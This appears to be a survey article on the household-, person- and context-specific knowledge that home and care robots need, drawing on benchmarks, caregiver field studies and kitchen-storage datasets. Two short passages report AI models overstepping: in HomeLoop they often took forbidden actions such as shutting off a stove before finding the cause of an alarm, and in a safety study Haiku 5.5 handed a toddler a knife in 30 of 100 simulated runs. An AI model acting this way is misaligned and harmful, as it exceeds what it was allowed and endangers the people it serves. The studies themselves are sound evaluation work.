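# Context and common sense in household and care robots

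## What a robot needs to know in a home or care facility

Household robots do chores in a private home, such as tidying, cooking and laundry. Care robots help old, ill or disabled people to eat, walk, wash and dress, at home or in a care facility. Both take orders from people who are not programmers and who speak to them as they would to another person, leaving out whatever a competent helper would already know. Roboticists usually call this missing knowledge "context" or "common sense", and giving it to a robot has turned out to be a separate task from building arms that work.

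The request "bring me a plate" leaves out where the plates are kept, what size is needed and what the plate is for. A robot that guesses badly opens four doors before the right one, or comes back with a serving dish or the last remaining plate from a grandmother's dinner set. These mistakes usually waste a minute and try the person's patience.

"Make my eggs the way I like them" is harder, because the request depends on a preference it doesn't state. The person could want the eggs fried or scrambled, runny or firm, with pepper or without. The robot can't undo a mistake in cooking eggs the way it can put a plate back in the cupboard. If the person is avoiding salt on a doctor's advice, a wrong guess could also affect their health.

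The third request comes from a caregiver in a care facility: "walk Mrs Jones to lunch". Mrs Jones, a resident, looks unsteady when she gets up, and the robot needs to know whether she always walks like that. If she does, it should offer support and go slowly. If the unsteadiness started this morning, she should probably sit down again while someone fetches a nurse. She may fall if the robot mistakes new unsteadiness for her normal walk. Treating her normal walk as an emergency delays her lunch, and staff who get the same false alarm every day will stop hurrying.

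### Three sorts of knowledge, and judgement

General household knowledge holds in most homes. For example, plates are kept in the kitchen, milk goes in the refrigerator, and a person who sways needs something to hold. A robot can have this knowledge before it leaves the factory. Household-specific knowledge applies to one home or facility, such as which drawer has the spoons or which corridor leads to the dining room. A robot can learn it only there, and it goes out of date when somebody reorganises the kitchen. Personal knowledge covers one person's belongings, preferences, routines, abilities and health. For Mrs Jones, the important fact is her personal baseline, the range of a measurement that is usual for her rather than for people her age. Here, the measurements are how steadily and how fast she walks. Much personal knowledge is known only to the caregivers who see a person every day.

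*What AIs are not Learning (and Why)* (Stefik, 2024) lists questions that a household robot would have to answer, and most fall under these headings. Where the washed pans go is household-specific. A family's tastes and diets are personal, and so are those of its guests, whom the robot may never have met. Deciding which clothes need washing takes some of each kind of knowledge.

A robot also needs to know less obvious preferences, such as the order in which a person likes to be served food and drink. *ADAPT* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which a program must find out a person's preferences by asking, includes a worked example in which Ron wants cereal and coffee. The program finds three cereals in the cabinet and asks which one he would like. It should have switched on the coffee machine first, because Ron likes to have coffee while he waits for his food.

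A robot that has the facts still needs judgement, which here means deciding which fact matters now and whether to act, look, ask or call someone. For the plate, looking takes little effort and a question is mildly annoying. For the eggs, a clarifying question (one the robot asks before acting, because the request or the situation is ambiguous) takes five seconds and prevents a ruined breakfast, but the robot should remember the answer so that it doesn't ask again every morning. Asking Mrs Jones is worthwhile but not enough, because people who feel unwell often say that they are fine. Some of the relevant facts last only a second or two. Stefik's list for a robot that feeds a disabled person, which draws on work at Cornell University, includes whether the person is still swallowing, coughing or talking, and whether a shake of the head means "wait".

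Current models seem to err towards doing too much. *HomeLoop* (2026) tests vision-language models by putting them in charge of robots in simulated homes full of networked sensors, some of them faulty. A vision-language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can also take in images, answer questions and write plans. In the 20 tasks, the same alert can have different causes. The best model scored 61.9 percent. More than twice as many failed runs involved doing something forbidden as missing something required, and models often shut off the stove before finding out why the alarm had sounded.

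### The coffee test

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak gave an early statement of the problem in an interview with the Brazilian magazine IDG Now, which is quoted in a blog post from July, Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007). He said "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never". His reasons were mostly about the house. The robot would have to get to it, open the door properly, go the wrong way and come back, find the kitchen, and detect "what might be a coffee machine". *What Does 'The Woz' Want?* (Weber, 2015) reported that Wozniak had since challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his Silicon Valley house and brew a perfect cup. People now call this the coffee test.

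Wozniak had said that a person needs 10 or 20 years to learn to make coffee. The blogger thought he was confused and replied that anyone can find the kitchen in an unfamiliar house in seconds. Both are right, and the reply rather supports Wozniak's point, because the visitor is that quick after spending those years in and out of kitchens. In an unfamiliar house, the visitor has no household-specific knowledge and relies on general household knowledge and what they can see by looking around.

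Robots have since made coffee, so the 2007 prediction no longer holds. TechSpot reported that Sunday Robotics' wheeled robot Memo prepared an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View. Making coffee in an unfamiliar house is a separate matter. The humanoid in *Being-0* (2025) fetched coffee in a laboratory, using a map that already showed which room the coffee machine was in. The blog post *can claude teach me to make coffee* describes a version of the test in which a person carried out directions from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model long since replaced by newer ones, and counted three mistakes that needed human intervention. The blogger estimated that an experienced person would need about seven minutes for the same job in an unfamiliar house.

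The 2007 version of the coffee test is an incomplete test of context because any drinkable coffee passes. Only the 2015 version, with its "perfect" cup, requires knowledge of the person, because what counts as perfect depends on who is drinking it.

### The parts of a robot, and where knowledge gets in

*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a set of household tests run mostly in simulation, uses a layout that illustrates current robots well. Suppose someone asks the robot, a two-armed AgiBot G1 on a mobile base, for a plate.

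The robot first needs to sense the room. It has one camera on its head and one on each wrist, readings from its joints, and a map of the home that it fills in as it moves.

A planner then turns the request into steps: go to the kitchen, open the cupboard, take a plate, come back. The planner is a vision-language model, and most of the robot's general household knowledge comes from the text and pictures the model was trained on before anyone connected it to a robot. Engineers used to supply this knowledge by hand. According to *From Multi-modal Property Dataset to Robot-centric Conceptual Knowledge About Household Objects* (2019), most of the nine knowledge bases then in use for service robots drew on databases that people had written, such as ConceptNet, WordNet and Cyc, and the robots could not connect most of the entries to anything their sensors picked up. Like the model, those databases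 had to fill the gap between what a user says and what the robot should do. In an example from *Understanding User Instructions by Utilizing Open Knowledge for Service Robots* (2016), a user mentions having a headache, which does not directly tell the robot to bring an aspirin.

Next, an executor converts each step into movement. It may use a library of skills, which are ready-made routines such as "move the gripper to this point", or a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Such models learn from demonstrations, often given by a person who controls the robot remotely while seeing through its cameras. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day steering a robot through pouring the same cup of coffee. Finally, verifier software checks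 whether the plate is in the gripper and triggers another try if it is not.

None of these parts can store the fact that this family keeps its plates to the left of the sink. The robot needs memory for that, and designers use several kinds. The simplest is a map with labels. In *Ludi 0.1* (2026), the robot can drive only to named points on a fixed map, so the names give it some household-specific knowledge from the start. Episodic memory is a stored record of particular past events that the robot can look up later, such as the plates being in the left cupboard on Tuesday. A user profile is a structured store of facts about a person, such as how they like their eggs, and is kept apart from the record of events. A personal baseline has to come from many measurements of the same person, so a single profile entry isn't enough. If the robot has no memory, the user has to include the fact in each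 request or answer a question about it each time.

Stored facts also become outdated. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still falls short when the home keeps changing while the robot works, when requests are open-ended, and when chores span several rooms.

How well a robot uses knowledge about a person depends partly on which part of the system receives it. Mao and colleagues had robots choose a drink, a snack, a piece of waste or an object on a sofa to fit a stated context, such as the user's preferences. InternVLA-A1.5, a vision-language-action model, chose correctly 10.8 percent of the time on its own and 40.0 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra as its planner. They credit the planner with translating the context into explicit instructions. An executor of this kind can do very little with "she has gone off sweet drinks" unless a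 planner turns it into an instruction such as "pick up the green tea".

### Knowledge and dexterity

A robot can fail at a chore because it lacks knowledge or because it lacks dexterity, and laundry requires both. The robot needs to know which clothes on the chair are dirty, whose socks these are, whether the jumper can go in a hot wash, and which shelf the towels belong on. It also needs the dexterity to handle cloth. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University points out that a shirt may be inside out with one sleeve caught under something else, and that lifting one corner moves all the rest. Fung wrote that, as of October 2026, no robot could reliably do the whole job from basket to ironing.

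The best recent laundry result required dexterity but almost no context. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that a robot from the French company Gobano folded towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry, with a success rate of 99.5 percent and at 68 percent of a human worker's output. This is a real advance, but every item was a white towel, and it didn't matter whose it was. By contrast, Basil, the robot barista in *Faulty Coffees* (2026), stands in a housing complex and uses personal knowledge to offer regular visitors their "usual", but the resident has to put the mug in the machine.

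Fung makes a similar distinction between what one robot can and cannot pass to another. Knowledge of what a shirt looks like, where its shoulders are likely to be and what counts as a good fold can transfer, but the movements used to fold it do not, because they depend on the robot's arms, fingers and sensors, and on whether the robot can fall over.

The roboticist Benjie Holson would say that robots are held back by their hands more than by a lack of common sense. Holson published 15 chore tests in September 2025 and expected the hardest to go unsolved for a year or more, but a robot from Physical Intelligence did 11 of the 15 within months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson says that putting the steps of making tea in order is easy, and that picking up the teapot and filling it is the challenge. Models pretrained on text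 and images already have the concept of a teapot. But Holson also warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might still make the robot fail. Such a failure would mean that a movement skill had not generalized beyond its training conditions, though an onlooker would take it for a lack of common sense.

In *RobotAgentBench*, Mao and colleagues scored "context reasoning", which only required the robot to touch the right object, separately from "manipulation", which required it to do the task. A system running Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 80.0 on context reasoning and 29.2 on manipulation. In the open-ended scenarios, such as preparing dinner or hosting guests, the best system of any design scored 15.4 out of 100. The researchers report that planners often wrote suitable instructions while the robots got stuck retrying one step.

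The 80.0 is weaker support for Holson's view than it first appears, because the researchers gave the robot the user's preferences as part of the task. The score measures whether a system can use personal knowledge it has been given, not whether it can find that knowledge out. Also, one scale counts correct choices and the other measures partial progress through a task, so the size of the gap means less than its direction. In a separate setting where the robot had to work out for itself which objects needed attention, the same Gemini system scored 36.5.

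Some failures come from neither cause. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model steering a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. In the simulator, they often misread their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so that rate doesn't estimate how often this would happen in a real kitchen. The results do show that a model can give the right answer in writing and still fail to recognise the same situation through a camera. Knowledge and dexterity also overlap in places. Pressing a fork into a ripe strawberry with the right force, another item on Stefik's feeding list, takes both knowledge of strawberries and motor skill.

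### What each kind of study can show

Because a failure can have many causes, it matters how researchers looked for them. Field observation can reveal what caregivers know about residents but never write down, though not whether a machine could use it. Surveys and datasets of where people keep things show how far general household knowledge will help a robot in a new kitchen. Simulation allows thousands of repeatable trials of memory and habit, but the simulated residents are only as irregular as the programmer made them. Laboratory robots handle real objects such as eggs and cloth, usually in a room that the researchers arranged. User studies can measure whether people tolerate a robot's questions, but they seldom last long enough to show how people feel after fifty of them. Clinical measurement establishes how much one person's walk varies from day to day, which any alarm about a change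 in it depends on, but it generally relies on instruments and conditions that a robot in a corridor will not have. Written scenarios are an easy way to test judgement, but they don't test perception. Deployments test all these abilities together in homes that nobody prepared for research. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes one example, a humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco. Deployments also make it hardest to tell what the robot itself contributed. DeGeurin notes that the home robot Neo does chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it from elsewhere. That person already knows what a plate cupboard looks like, so a completed chore doesn't show that the robot does.

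## Field studies of what caregivers know about residents

The caregivers who see Mrs Jones every day could probably say at once whether she always walks unsteadily. Researchers have shadowed caregivers on their shifts and interviewed them about their work to find out what else they know and how much of it anyone writes down.

Stegner and Mutlu (2022), in *Designing for Caregiving*, studied caregivers with robots in mind. In August and September 2021 they worked at a suburban, not-for-profit facility in the US Midwest with 60 assisted living apartments and 85 independent living ones. Residents in assisted living can get help at any hour with tasks such as using the toilet or getting out of bed. Those in independent living need only light help, such as with medication or dressing, mostly at set times. Seven caregivers took part, all women, with between one month and 26 years of experience.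 The 13 sessions included eight observations, each lasting half a shift or a whole one, and five interviews of 30 to 60 minutes. During the shifts, the observer took notes but made no recordings, and she waited outside whenever a resident didn't want her in the room.

### Abilities, routines and preferences

The caregivers adjusted to what each resident could do. One spoke loudly, directly into the ear of a woman who was very hard of hearing. Another said that a couple of residents with cognitive impairments never press the call button, so staff have to remember to check on them. A robot that waits for calls would not respond when these residents needed help, and it could not identify them from anything in their rooms.

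Caregivers also knew residents' routines. In assisted living, the residents all went to bed at around the same time, and caregivers who had been with them long enough knew in which order to help them. In independent living, punctuality mattered most, because a resident could be upset if the caregiver came five minutes late.

One caregiver described even more detailed preferences, such as which blankets a resident likes, the order in which they go on, and how the resident settles into bed. The caregiver said that none of this goes into the medical record, so every new caregiver has to learn it again. Another said that residents sometimes don't know their routine until they start working with a caregiver and find that they like things a certain way.

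Seven caregivers at one site is a small sample, but a Swedish study found much the same. *Tensions between real-world practices and the digitalization paradigm for data-driven services* (Hellstrand, Kornevs and colleagues, 2024) draws on 86 hours that one researcher spent over four months on a nursing-home ward with 12 residents. The assistant nurses knew that one man always had oatmeal with lingonberry jam and plain toast, and what water temperature people liked in the shower. They gave one resident a longer shower slot because he hated being rushed, and seated two others in the kitchen while cooking because both liked company. This is fairly good independent support, since the study took place in a different country and care system and the researchers weren't looking for jobs for a robot.

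*Factors Influencing the Implementation of Non‐Pharmacological Interventions for Behavioural and Psychological Symptoms*, a systematic review, lists staff who are new, or who don't know a resident's history and preferences, among the obstacles to dementia care without drugs. A robot would also lack this knowledge on its first day.

### What goes into the care record

Caregivers at the Midwestern facility keep an electronic chart, where they record the services they have provided, residents' general health and, as one of them put it, "anything that was out of the ordinary". The next caregiver relies on these notes because the previous one has often gone home by then.

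Such a chart works well between people who already know the residents. A note that Mrs Jones was unsteady this morning is useful to a colleague who has seen her walk on other mornings. A robot that read a year of these notes would have only a list of exceptions. It could guess that the days without a note were ordinary, but it still wouldn't know what an ordinary day looks like for her, which is the personal baseline it needs.

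In Sweden, rules decide much of what staff may record. The medical journal covers treatment, and the social journal covers the care services that the authorities have granted. Hellstrand and colleagues give an example of what these journals leave out. When a woman they call Inga moved down from the ward upstairs, two assistant nurses ran quickly through her neck collar, her medicines and her sensitivity to lactose, and added that all this was in her journals. Then they explained that Inga likes to sing, gets noisy when she is left alone, and does well in the kitchen with some music on. Staff mostly share this kind of knowledge by talking, but some of it reaches written care plans, which the ward changed on a few occasions after assistant nurses had noticed changes in a resident.

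Many homes try to fill the gap with a life story, a form about the resident's past and habits that relatives usually complete. Melander, Zingmark and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant Nurses' Experiences of Life Story Documentation*, interviewed 16 assistant nurses from three Swedish homes that use these forms. The nurses valued them but said they included little about current habits and were rarely up to date. The forms were also hard to find, since one might be in an office binder or at the bottom of a resident's walker basket. An entry such as "Alcohol habits: Yes" might describe an alcoholic or someone who has a glass of wine every other Sunday. One man kept unscrewing light bulbs and pulling out wires in a panic, and staff did not know why until a visiting acquaintance mentioned that the man had nearly burned to death as a child.

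Better forms would help. *Life story templates in dementia care* describes six templates in which about two-thirds of the questions are about the person's present needs and habits, including how they like their hair and how they take their coffee. A robot could use the answers to such questions directly.

But a written preference may not describe the care a resident receives. In *Promoting Family/Friend Involvement in Care Planning in Care Homes*, relatives and friends said that care plans set out what a resident liked, but that staff often gave generic care anyway. One participant had seen excellent care in homes with badly written plans. A robot that treated the plan as a description of daily life would be wrong in both kinds of home.

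In *Daily Monitoring of Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms of Dementia in Residential Care*, Malm, Bielsten and colleagues (2026) had staff in four Swedish nursing-home units use an app to rate symptoms such as agitation and anxiety in eight residents, up to three times a day for 90 days. Staff completed 75 percent of the expected entries on average, with a range of 33 to 90 percent for individual residents. By the last month an entry took about 46 seconds, down from 77 in the first. The existing national registry usually gets an entry every six months or less often, so the app recorded symptoms far more often and produced the kind of repeated record that a personal baseline requires. But staff had trouble telling overlapping symptoms apart, and the form mostly covers symptoms chosen in advance.

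### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what a person knows and uses but finds hard to put into words. Kejžar and Turunen (2024), in *The ecosystem of human capital in care homes*, contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can express in words and numbers and pass on in documents. In a care home, explicit knowledge includes medical files, care plans and shift reports. Tacit knowledge includes intuition and hunches, and shows in how a caregiver feeds a resident or talks to them.

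A Norwegian study with a different purpose recorded an example of what caregivers know about residents. In *New quality regulations versus established nursing home practice*, Sandvoll, Kristoffersen and Hauge (2012) examined why new regulations had so little effect on daily care. Their fieldwork in 2008 and 2009 covered 45 nurses and nursing aides in two nursing homes. In one scene, an aide helps a man to bed for a nap after dinner. She lowers his trousers before he gets in, spreads a towel on the bedside stand and puts two urine bottles on it. When the researcher remarks that she seems to remember every detail, she answers, "I just know."

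The researcher then asked whether this was written anywhere. The aide said no, and explained that he likes it that way and doesn't like the bottles to get too full. She could put this knowledge into words as soon as somebody asked, and the same is true of the blankets and the oatmeal. A robot could learn such things by asking, or caregivers could enter them with programming tools that some researchers are developing.

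Other knowledge is harder for caregivers to put into words. When Sandvoll and colleagues asked staff to describe how they worked as a whole, the staff couldn't. The researchers explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of habitus, a shared way of thinking and acting that a group takes for granted. Aides picked it up over years, partly by watching the small things colleagues did. Stegner and Mutlu saw similar skills. Residents who wanted something sometimes just stared at a caregiver until she came over, and caregivers listened at doors for very quiet replies. Noticing that someone is becoming ill is probably a similar skill.

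*Parents’ tacit knowledge of their child with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities* suggests that this kind of knowledge is hard to write down. The parents read very slight signs in their children, and one mother said the nuance is almost always lost in a written file. Several thought video would work better if someone discussed it with the new caregiver. That is mildly encouraging for robots, which can learn from video, but a caregiver would have to find time to explain the clips.

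Caregivers interviewed for *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) often noticed that a person with dementia was disoriented and deliberately did not correct them. Choosing not to intervene can be good judgement, but a chart of services provided has no place to record it. A robot that learned only from recorded actions might treat the lack of a correction as an oversight and start correcting the person itself.

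Residents also keep things back, and no one can record a habit that a resident has never mentioned. One resident of the Slovenian care home that Kejžar and Turunen studied reported being very modest and said it was hard to discuss personal habits when there were so few staff. This resident put up with small inconveniences and spoke up only when something was really wrong.

New human employees face the same gaps. The Slovenian home gives each of them a mentor, typically for about a month, and then pairs them with experienced colleagues. *Caregiver-reported good practices and their associations with care-recipient condition in dementia care* reports that homes with high staff turnover find this difficult, and it compiles a list of good practices for newcomers from experienced workers' written answers. Such a list could be useful to a robot, but its advice is for dementia care in general, so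 it can't include facts about individual residents, such as why one man is afraid of light bulbs.

### Residents try a robot

Few people have ever used a robot, which limits what can be learned by asking them what they want from one. For *Situated Participatory Design*, Stegner, Senft and Mutlu (2023) returned to the Midwestern facility in summer 2022 with a Stretch, a slim, wheeled robot with one arm. In participatory design, the people who will use a product help design it. "Situated" means they did so in their own rooms, with the real robot and their own belongings.

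Nine residents aged 77 to 94 took part. In a first session of an hour, each described a typical day, saw what the robot could do, and worked out a task for it. The robot then came back on two other days to do the task while the researchers stayed out of sight, one driving it and one typing what it said. Afterwards, three caregivers commented on the designs. Four of the residents ended up with these:

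| Task | When it starts | How the robot comes in | How much it talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring a water bottle | At agreed times or on request | Knocks and waits for an answer | Light conversation |
| Deliver the mail | When the mail arrives | Knocks or announces itself, then enters | Reports on progress, little else |
| Move a cup of water | When the resident presses a button | Knocks and waits | Complex conversation |
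| Bring a cup of ice | At 4 pm sharp | Goes in if the door is open, otherwise knocks and enters | Very little |

A robot could not work out each resident's preferences from general household knowledge alone. Knocking and waiting is a polite default, but it is wrong for a resident who wants the robot to come straight in with the mail.

Most residents also changed their minds once they had used the robot. One was sure it should deliver the mail without speaking. After the first visit, this resident asked for spoken updates, because the robot was slow and came in where it was hard to see. After the second, the resident wanted it to make conversation. The resident who ended up with the ice had first asked for the morning newspaper, but the paper came late, so the robot did too. Ice for an afternoon cocktail turned out to be a better idea. Another resident couldn't say in advance what the robot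 should do and expected to find out by trying it. A fourth was curious beforehand but became distressed when the robot moved around the room, and withdrew from the study.

A user profile that is filled in on the first day and never updated is likely to become inaccurate, partly because residents' abilities change. During the visits, one resident had parked a scooter in the robot's path, and another couldn't hear its speech that day. Stegner, Senft and Mutlu (2023), in *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults*, mention a resident whose mobility and dexterity depended heavily on whether they had recently taken their medication. A profile entry saying that this person can hold a cup might stop being true within the same day.

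A few residents preferred the robot for some tasks because they felt like a nuisance when they asked a caregiver. If that finding holds up, people like the modest resident in Slovenia might tell a robot about small wishes they never mention to staff.

People operated the robot throughout, so the study shows what residents want but not whether a robot could work that out on its own. Two short visits were also too few for the novelty to wear off. The bigger limitation is that the researchers included only volunteers who could give informed consent, which excluded people with severe cognitive impairment. Those residents are the least able to tell a robot what they like, so a robot helping them would depend most on what caregivers know.

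### What staff want from robots

In their interviews, Stegner and Mutlu asked caregivers to sketch a robot that could help them. The robots they drew had two arms, a smiling face and a mobile base. Caregivers wanted the robot to lift people, mop up spills and check on residents, and one imagined telling it, "Go check on Mrs. Jones in 307." They were less keen on a robot that offers comfort, and most preferred it to take over chores so that they could comfort residents themselves.

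None of the caregivers had any experience of robots outside films and other media, and they said they would need to meet one. The study is therefore much stronger evidence of what caregivers know, which the researchers watched them use, than of what robots should do. The caregivers also asked for some things that current robots can't do, such as moving safely around the long oxygen tubes in some residents' rooms.

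The wider literature has the same problem. *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies from 11 countries. Staff wanted help with physically demanding work in nine of the studies, and a robot that would monitor residents and raise the alarm in eight. In several, they also wanted it to adapt to each person's abilities, routines and preferences. But eight of the studies included fewer than ten nursing staff, all 15 used people who were easy to recruit, and only five demonstrated a prototype. The 15 include both of the earlier studies from the Midwestern facility, so the review is only partly independent confirmation.

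In a study of a robotic shower, staff said they also use bath time to talk with residents, build relationships and check for changes such as damaged skin. Giving this task to a robot could therefore remove one of the ways caregivers learn about residents, unless the robot detected the same things and reported them.

More recent work has larger samples but still relies heavily on caregivers imagining robots. An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 nursing assistants at five facilities in Chengdu, China, in late 2025 for *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities*, largely about robots that facilities might introduce in future. Like the American caregivers, the nursing assistants hoped for safety monitoring and help with repetitive physical work. They were more welcoming towards emotional support from a robot, which they thought would ease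 the strain on staff. The American caregivers' doubts about robots providing comfort may therefore not be typical, although only five of the 18 facilities invited agreed to take part.

Evidence from robots in actual use is rarer. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) reports on a robot that led conversations at several dementia-care sites. Caregivers' knowledge of residents' good and bad spells, past traumas and daily routines helped determine when the robot should start talking, pause or change the subject. The researchers concluded that software for judging a resident's engagement has to build on what caregivers know, which supports Stegner and Mutlu's account.

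### When wishes conflict

Even a robot that knows a resident well needs to know whose instructions to follow. Stegner and Mutlu give the example of a resident with diabetes who asks a robot for candy. They suggest that the robot should tell the resident it has to check with a caregiver first, and ask the caregiver how to handle such requests in future. This protects the resident's health, but it also means that an adult needs a caregiver's permission to have candy.

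All three caregivers who commented on the residents' designs wanted some supervision of the robot, and all three thought residents should be able to ask it for things. One raised the ethical question of how to respect people's dignity and choices while doing what is safest. Trainum and colleagues found the same tension between safety and autonomy across their 15 studies. In two of them staff wanted final control, mainly for safety, while in others they worried about residents' autonomy. Caregivers haven't agreed on how to balance the two, so engineers can't simply copy current practice.

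People also disagree about what a robot may know and repeat. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025) asked residents, caregivers and relatives about a robot that walks residents to therapy and chats on the way. Residents seemed happy for it to know about their hobbies and former jobs. Some caregivers objected to any talk of family or health in a hallway, where others can hear, and all the relatives disliked giving the robot information about the family. The robot would need to keep a record of who has agreed to share each fact and where it may mention that fact.

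A resident may want the robot to come straight in when the facility's policy is to knock and wait. In their paper on personalization, Stegner and colleagues note that human caregivers may bend such a rule for someone they know well, whereas a robot might have to follow it strictly. For the robot to make the same exception, someone would have to write down an arrangement that staff and resident had never needed to discuss.

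## Surveys and datasets of where people keep things

A robot new to a home may have no one to ask where the blankets are, so it has to guess from where people generally keep them. How much that helps depends on how alike homes are. Researchers have studied this by asking large numbers of people where things belong and by checking guesses against real kitchens.

### Where people think things belong

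Cha, Forlizzi and Srinivasa (2015), in *Robots in the Home*, studied how people organise their kitchens, published a dataset of real kitchens, and tested it on the task of putting objects back. Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022), in *Housekeep*, surveyed 372 online workers about a broader range of rooms. Each worker saw an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen, and sorted the room's furniture and surfaces into three groups: places where the object belongs in a tidy house, places where it turns up in an untidy one, and places where it would hardly ever be. Ten workers judged each combination of 268 kinds of object and 17 kinds of room, which took 1,633 hours in all.

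For about 90 percent of the data, agreement among workers was "fair to moderate" on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. This slightly overstates how much they agreed, because the researchers kept only the eight most similar answers out of every ten. Workers agreed most about tools, stationery and sports equipment, and least about fruit, packaged food and medicines. The disagreement over medicines is a problem for care robots, since people may well want one to fetch their pills.

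Kant and colleagues turned the answers into a tidying test in 14 simulated homes. An object counts as correctly placed if more than half the workers would have put it there. Their robot correctly placed 30 percent of objects of the kinds it had trained on and 23 percent of other objects, even though the simulator identified everything it saw. Those scores reflect the language models of 2022 and are now mostly of historical interest. The survey answers remain more useful, but the majority rule limits what they can test, because a robot that learned a family's unusual place for the fruit bowl would lose marks for using it.

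### Finding hidden things in real kitchens

A bottle opener may not be where people agree it belongs. In *Break Out the Silverware*, Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman (2025) compared guesses about where items were kept with their actual locations, in what they call the Stored Household Item Challenge. They collected 100 pairs, each with an item and a picture, from 74 people's kitchens, and the owners marked the drawer or cabinet that held the item. Most of the items were bottle openers, Tupperware, painkillers or screwdrivers. Each picture showed an average of about 19 containers.

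Three freelance annotators, two from the US and one from Ireland, picked the right container 38, 27 and 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for random picks. So homes have a good deal in common, but a stranger who relies on that will still look in the wrong place first in about two-thirds of kitchens. Each annotator contributed 2,860 labels to the project, so lack of practice doesn't explain the errors. The choice of items might explain some of them, since painkillers and screwdrivers have no obvious place in a kitchen. People would probably do better with plates.

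Agreement between annotators was a kappa of 0.372. If all 19 containers were equally popular, that would mean two annotators chose the same one about 40 percent of the time, slightly more often than they chose the right one. On a larger set of 6,500 pairs, built from public kitchen photographs, kappa was 0.354, ranging from 0.494 for bottle openers and 0.478 for plates to 0.27 for Tupperware. The true locations of the items in those photographs are unknown, so the larger set can only show where people expect things to be.

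Levi Richter and colleagues also built a program, called NOAM, that turns the picture into text before guessing where an item is kept. An image model first outlines every drawer and cabinet door, along with the countertop and landmarks such as the sink and oven. The program then works out each container's shape, whether it is above or below the counter, and what it is next to. It turns these details into a short description, such as "cabinet door below the countertop, located below the sink". The researchers found that phrases such as "wider than tall" worked better than measurements. A language model receives the numbered descriptions, the name of the item and four solved examples, one of which puts trash bags under the sink. It outputs a container number or "None", and the program looks up the outline for that number. The process takes about 13 seconds, mostly to find the containers.

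NOAM was right 23 percent of the time with either GPT-4 or LLaMA-3.3 as its language model. That is well above chance and fairly impressive for a language model that has no view of the kitchen. The researchers report no significant difference between NOAM and the human annotators, but this is weak evidence that it matches them. With only 100 items and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, even a 15-point gap between NOAM and the best annotator wasn't statistically significant.

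The comparison with other models is less fair than it looks, because the annotators and NOAM chose from containers that were already outlined, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several others had to give the coordinates of a box around the right container. Those models scored between 1 and 8 percent, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1 percent. Picking at random from the outlined containers should score about 6 percent, so much of the difference in these scores must reflect how well a model draws boxes.

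The pass mark made the problem worse. A box had to have an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true container (the area the two share divided by the total area they cover). When the researchers checked boxes by eye, they found fully correct ones with an overlap as low as about 0.365, and no wrong ones above 0.17. A pass mark between those two values would have separated right from wrong better than 0.5. LLaMA-4's boxes overlapped the right container more than random picks did on average (0.094 against 0.062), yet it scored 1 percent. Its boxes may often have been in roughly the right part of the kitchen.

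No one seems to have published results for 2026 models on the challenge, and the models in the original comparison are several generations old. A useful rerun would give current models the picture with the containers already numbered. They would very likely beat 23 percent. How far they could outperform the annotators is harder to predict, because a photograph of closed doors may not contain the answer.

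### How many doors a good guess saves

If an item is in one of a kitchen's 19 containers, a robot with no information about which one opens them in random order. The item is equally likely to be in the first container the robot opens, the last or any in between, so the robot opens (1 + 19) / 2 = 10 containers on average.

A robot might start with a guess that is right 34 percent of the time, the average of the three annotators, and search blindly if the guess is wrong. In 34 percent of cases it opens one door. In the other 66 percent it opens one wrong door and then searches the remaining 18, which takes (1 + 18) / 2 = 9.5 more on average, or 10.5 in total. The overall average is 0.34 × 1 + 0.66 × 10.5, or about 7.3 doors. With NOAM's 23 percent it is about 8.3, compared with one door for a robot that knows where the item is.

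A robot searching blindly therefore opens nine wrong containers. Human-level general household knowledge would eliminate fewer than three of those openings, while knowing this particular kitchen would eliminate all nine. If opening and checking a container takes half a minute, a robot relying on general knowledge needs more than three and a half minutes to fetch a bottle opener that the owner could find in seconds.

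The figure of 7.3 is somewhat pessimistic, because people don't search blindly after one wrong guess. Someone who doesn't find the spoons in the top drawer tries the drawer below it before the cabinet over the refrigerator. But the example also omits things that make real searches longer, such as an item being behind a stack of bowls or in another room. A robot that remembers where it found the item has to do the search only once.

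Recent search systems use more than a single guess about where an object is. In *Knowing Where to Look* (2026), a two-armed humanoid on wheels combines guesses about likely places with a record of which parts of the room it hasn't seen. In some of the 48 trials, the researchers hid duct tape in a storage drawer or peanut butter in a pantry cabinet. *CMAR-search* (2026) adds memory to common sense. Its robot groups nearby furniture into areas, such as a refrigerator, two counters and a cabinet that together look like a place for food. It also opens closed containers as it searches.

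### Why arrangements differ

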